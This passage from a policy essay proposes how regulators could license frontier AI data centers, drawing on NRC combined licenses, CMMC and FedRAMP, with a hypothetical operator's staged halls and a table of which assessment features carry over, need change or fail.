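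Some checks have to happen during construction, because a hidden device is far harder to find in a finished building. Inspectors can see where the cables run before the builders close the walls, and can check that crates of chips arrive with their seals intact. An early visit also lets the owner fix problems cheaply. If inspectors saw on the drawings that Tamarack's weight storage shared a room with ordinary customer equipment, moving a wall would cost little, but moving it after the chips were running would mean weeks of lost work.

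The combined license issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suits frontier AI data centers. It lets a company get approval for a plant's site, design and operation before building. The license lists the tests the finished plant must pass, and the company can't load nuclear fuel until the NRC finds that it has passed them. The NRC made that finding for Vogtle Unit 3, a reactor in Georgia, in August 2022. Writing the tests in advance protects investors from a regulator that changes its mind, and spares the regulator arguments, after the money is spent, about what the standard meant.

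Tamarack could have a similar license. Suppose it plans four halls of 200 MW each, opening four months apart. The agency approves the design, then tests each hall before it opens. A hall that passes may train and store frontier models. One with minor faults gets provisional approval for 90 days, on the condition that no frontier weights enter it. CMMC's conditional status, by contrast, lets a company keep handling sensitive data while it closes gaps. A missing screen lock can be fixed while the weights are in the hall, but an uncapped link has to be fixed before they arrive.

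A weakness of provisional approval is that once customers depend on the first three halls, the agency will find it much harder to refuse the fourth or withdraw approval from the others. The law could make the first hall's approval lapse automatically if the operator misses the deadline, unless an official extends it.

The hardware keeps changing after a data center opens. In October 2026, Epoch revised its expectations for the Cedar Rapids site from one type of AI chip to a mix of two. Every new generation of chips brings new firmware and perhaps a new way to copy data out of memory. CMMC's three-year interval is therefore too long. If the record for computing capacity at a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold in that time.

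A yearly visit, with smaller checks after important changes, would cover most of this. The law would need to list the changes that count, such as new chips or firmware, another connection to the outside, a new tenant with access to the weight storage, or the sale of the site. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one should not count, because it happens too often for assessors to check each time. If each site had three changes that counted a year and checking each one took six people two weeks, 40 sites would need another 33 full-time staff. That is a modest addition, and it would spare operators a complete reassessment after every change.

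The table applies these points to the main features of CMMC and FedRAMP.

| Feature | Where it comes from | In a compute license | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting assessors before they work | Both | Carries over | The agency needs it for its own specialists too |
| Waiting period between advising and assessing | Both | Carries over | It will exclude some of the few chip experts |
| Reports of foreign ownership | FedRAMP | Carries over | Assessors' files would help a thief |
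| Yearly declaration by a senior executive | CMMC | Carries over | It needs penalties that don't depend on government payments |
| An official reads the findings and decides | FedRAMP | Carries over | It fits the limits on delegating public power |
| Officials can repeat an assessment and override it | CMMC | Carries over | They should test some conditions at every site |
| Security requirements from NIST | Both | Needs change | Add weight theft, AI hardware, buildings and a named class of attacker |
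| Time to repair gaps | Both | Needs change | Keep frontier weights out until the operator closes serious gaps |
| Three-year certificate | CMMC | Needs change | Check yearly and after important hardware changes |
| Automated evidence | FedRAMP | Needs change | The agency sets the tests and verifies the list of machines |
| Waivers | CMMC | Needs change | Make them short, signed and known to Congress |
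| The company chooses and pays its assessor | Both | Fails | A few owners would supply most of an assessor's income |
| A private firm makes the final decision | CMMC | Fails | A license needs a public decision that a court can review |
| A growing market supplies more assessors | CMMC | Fails | Forty sites can support only a few firms |
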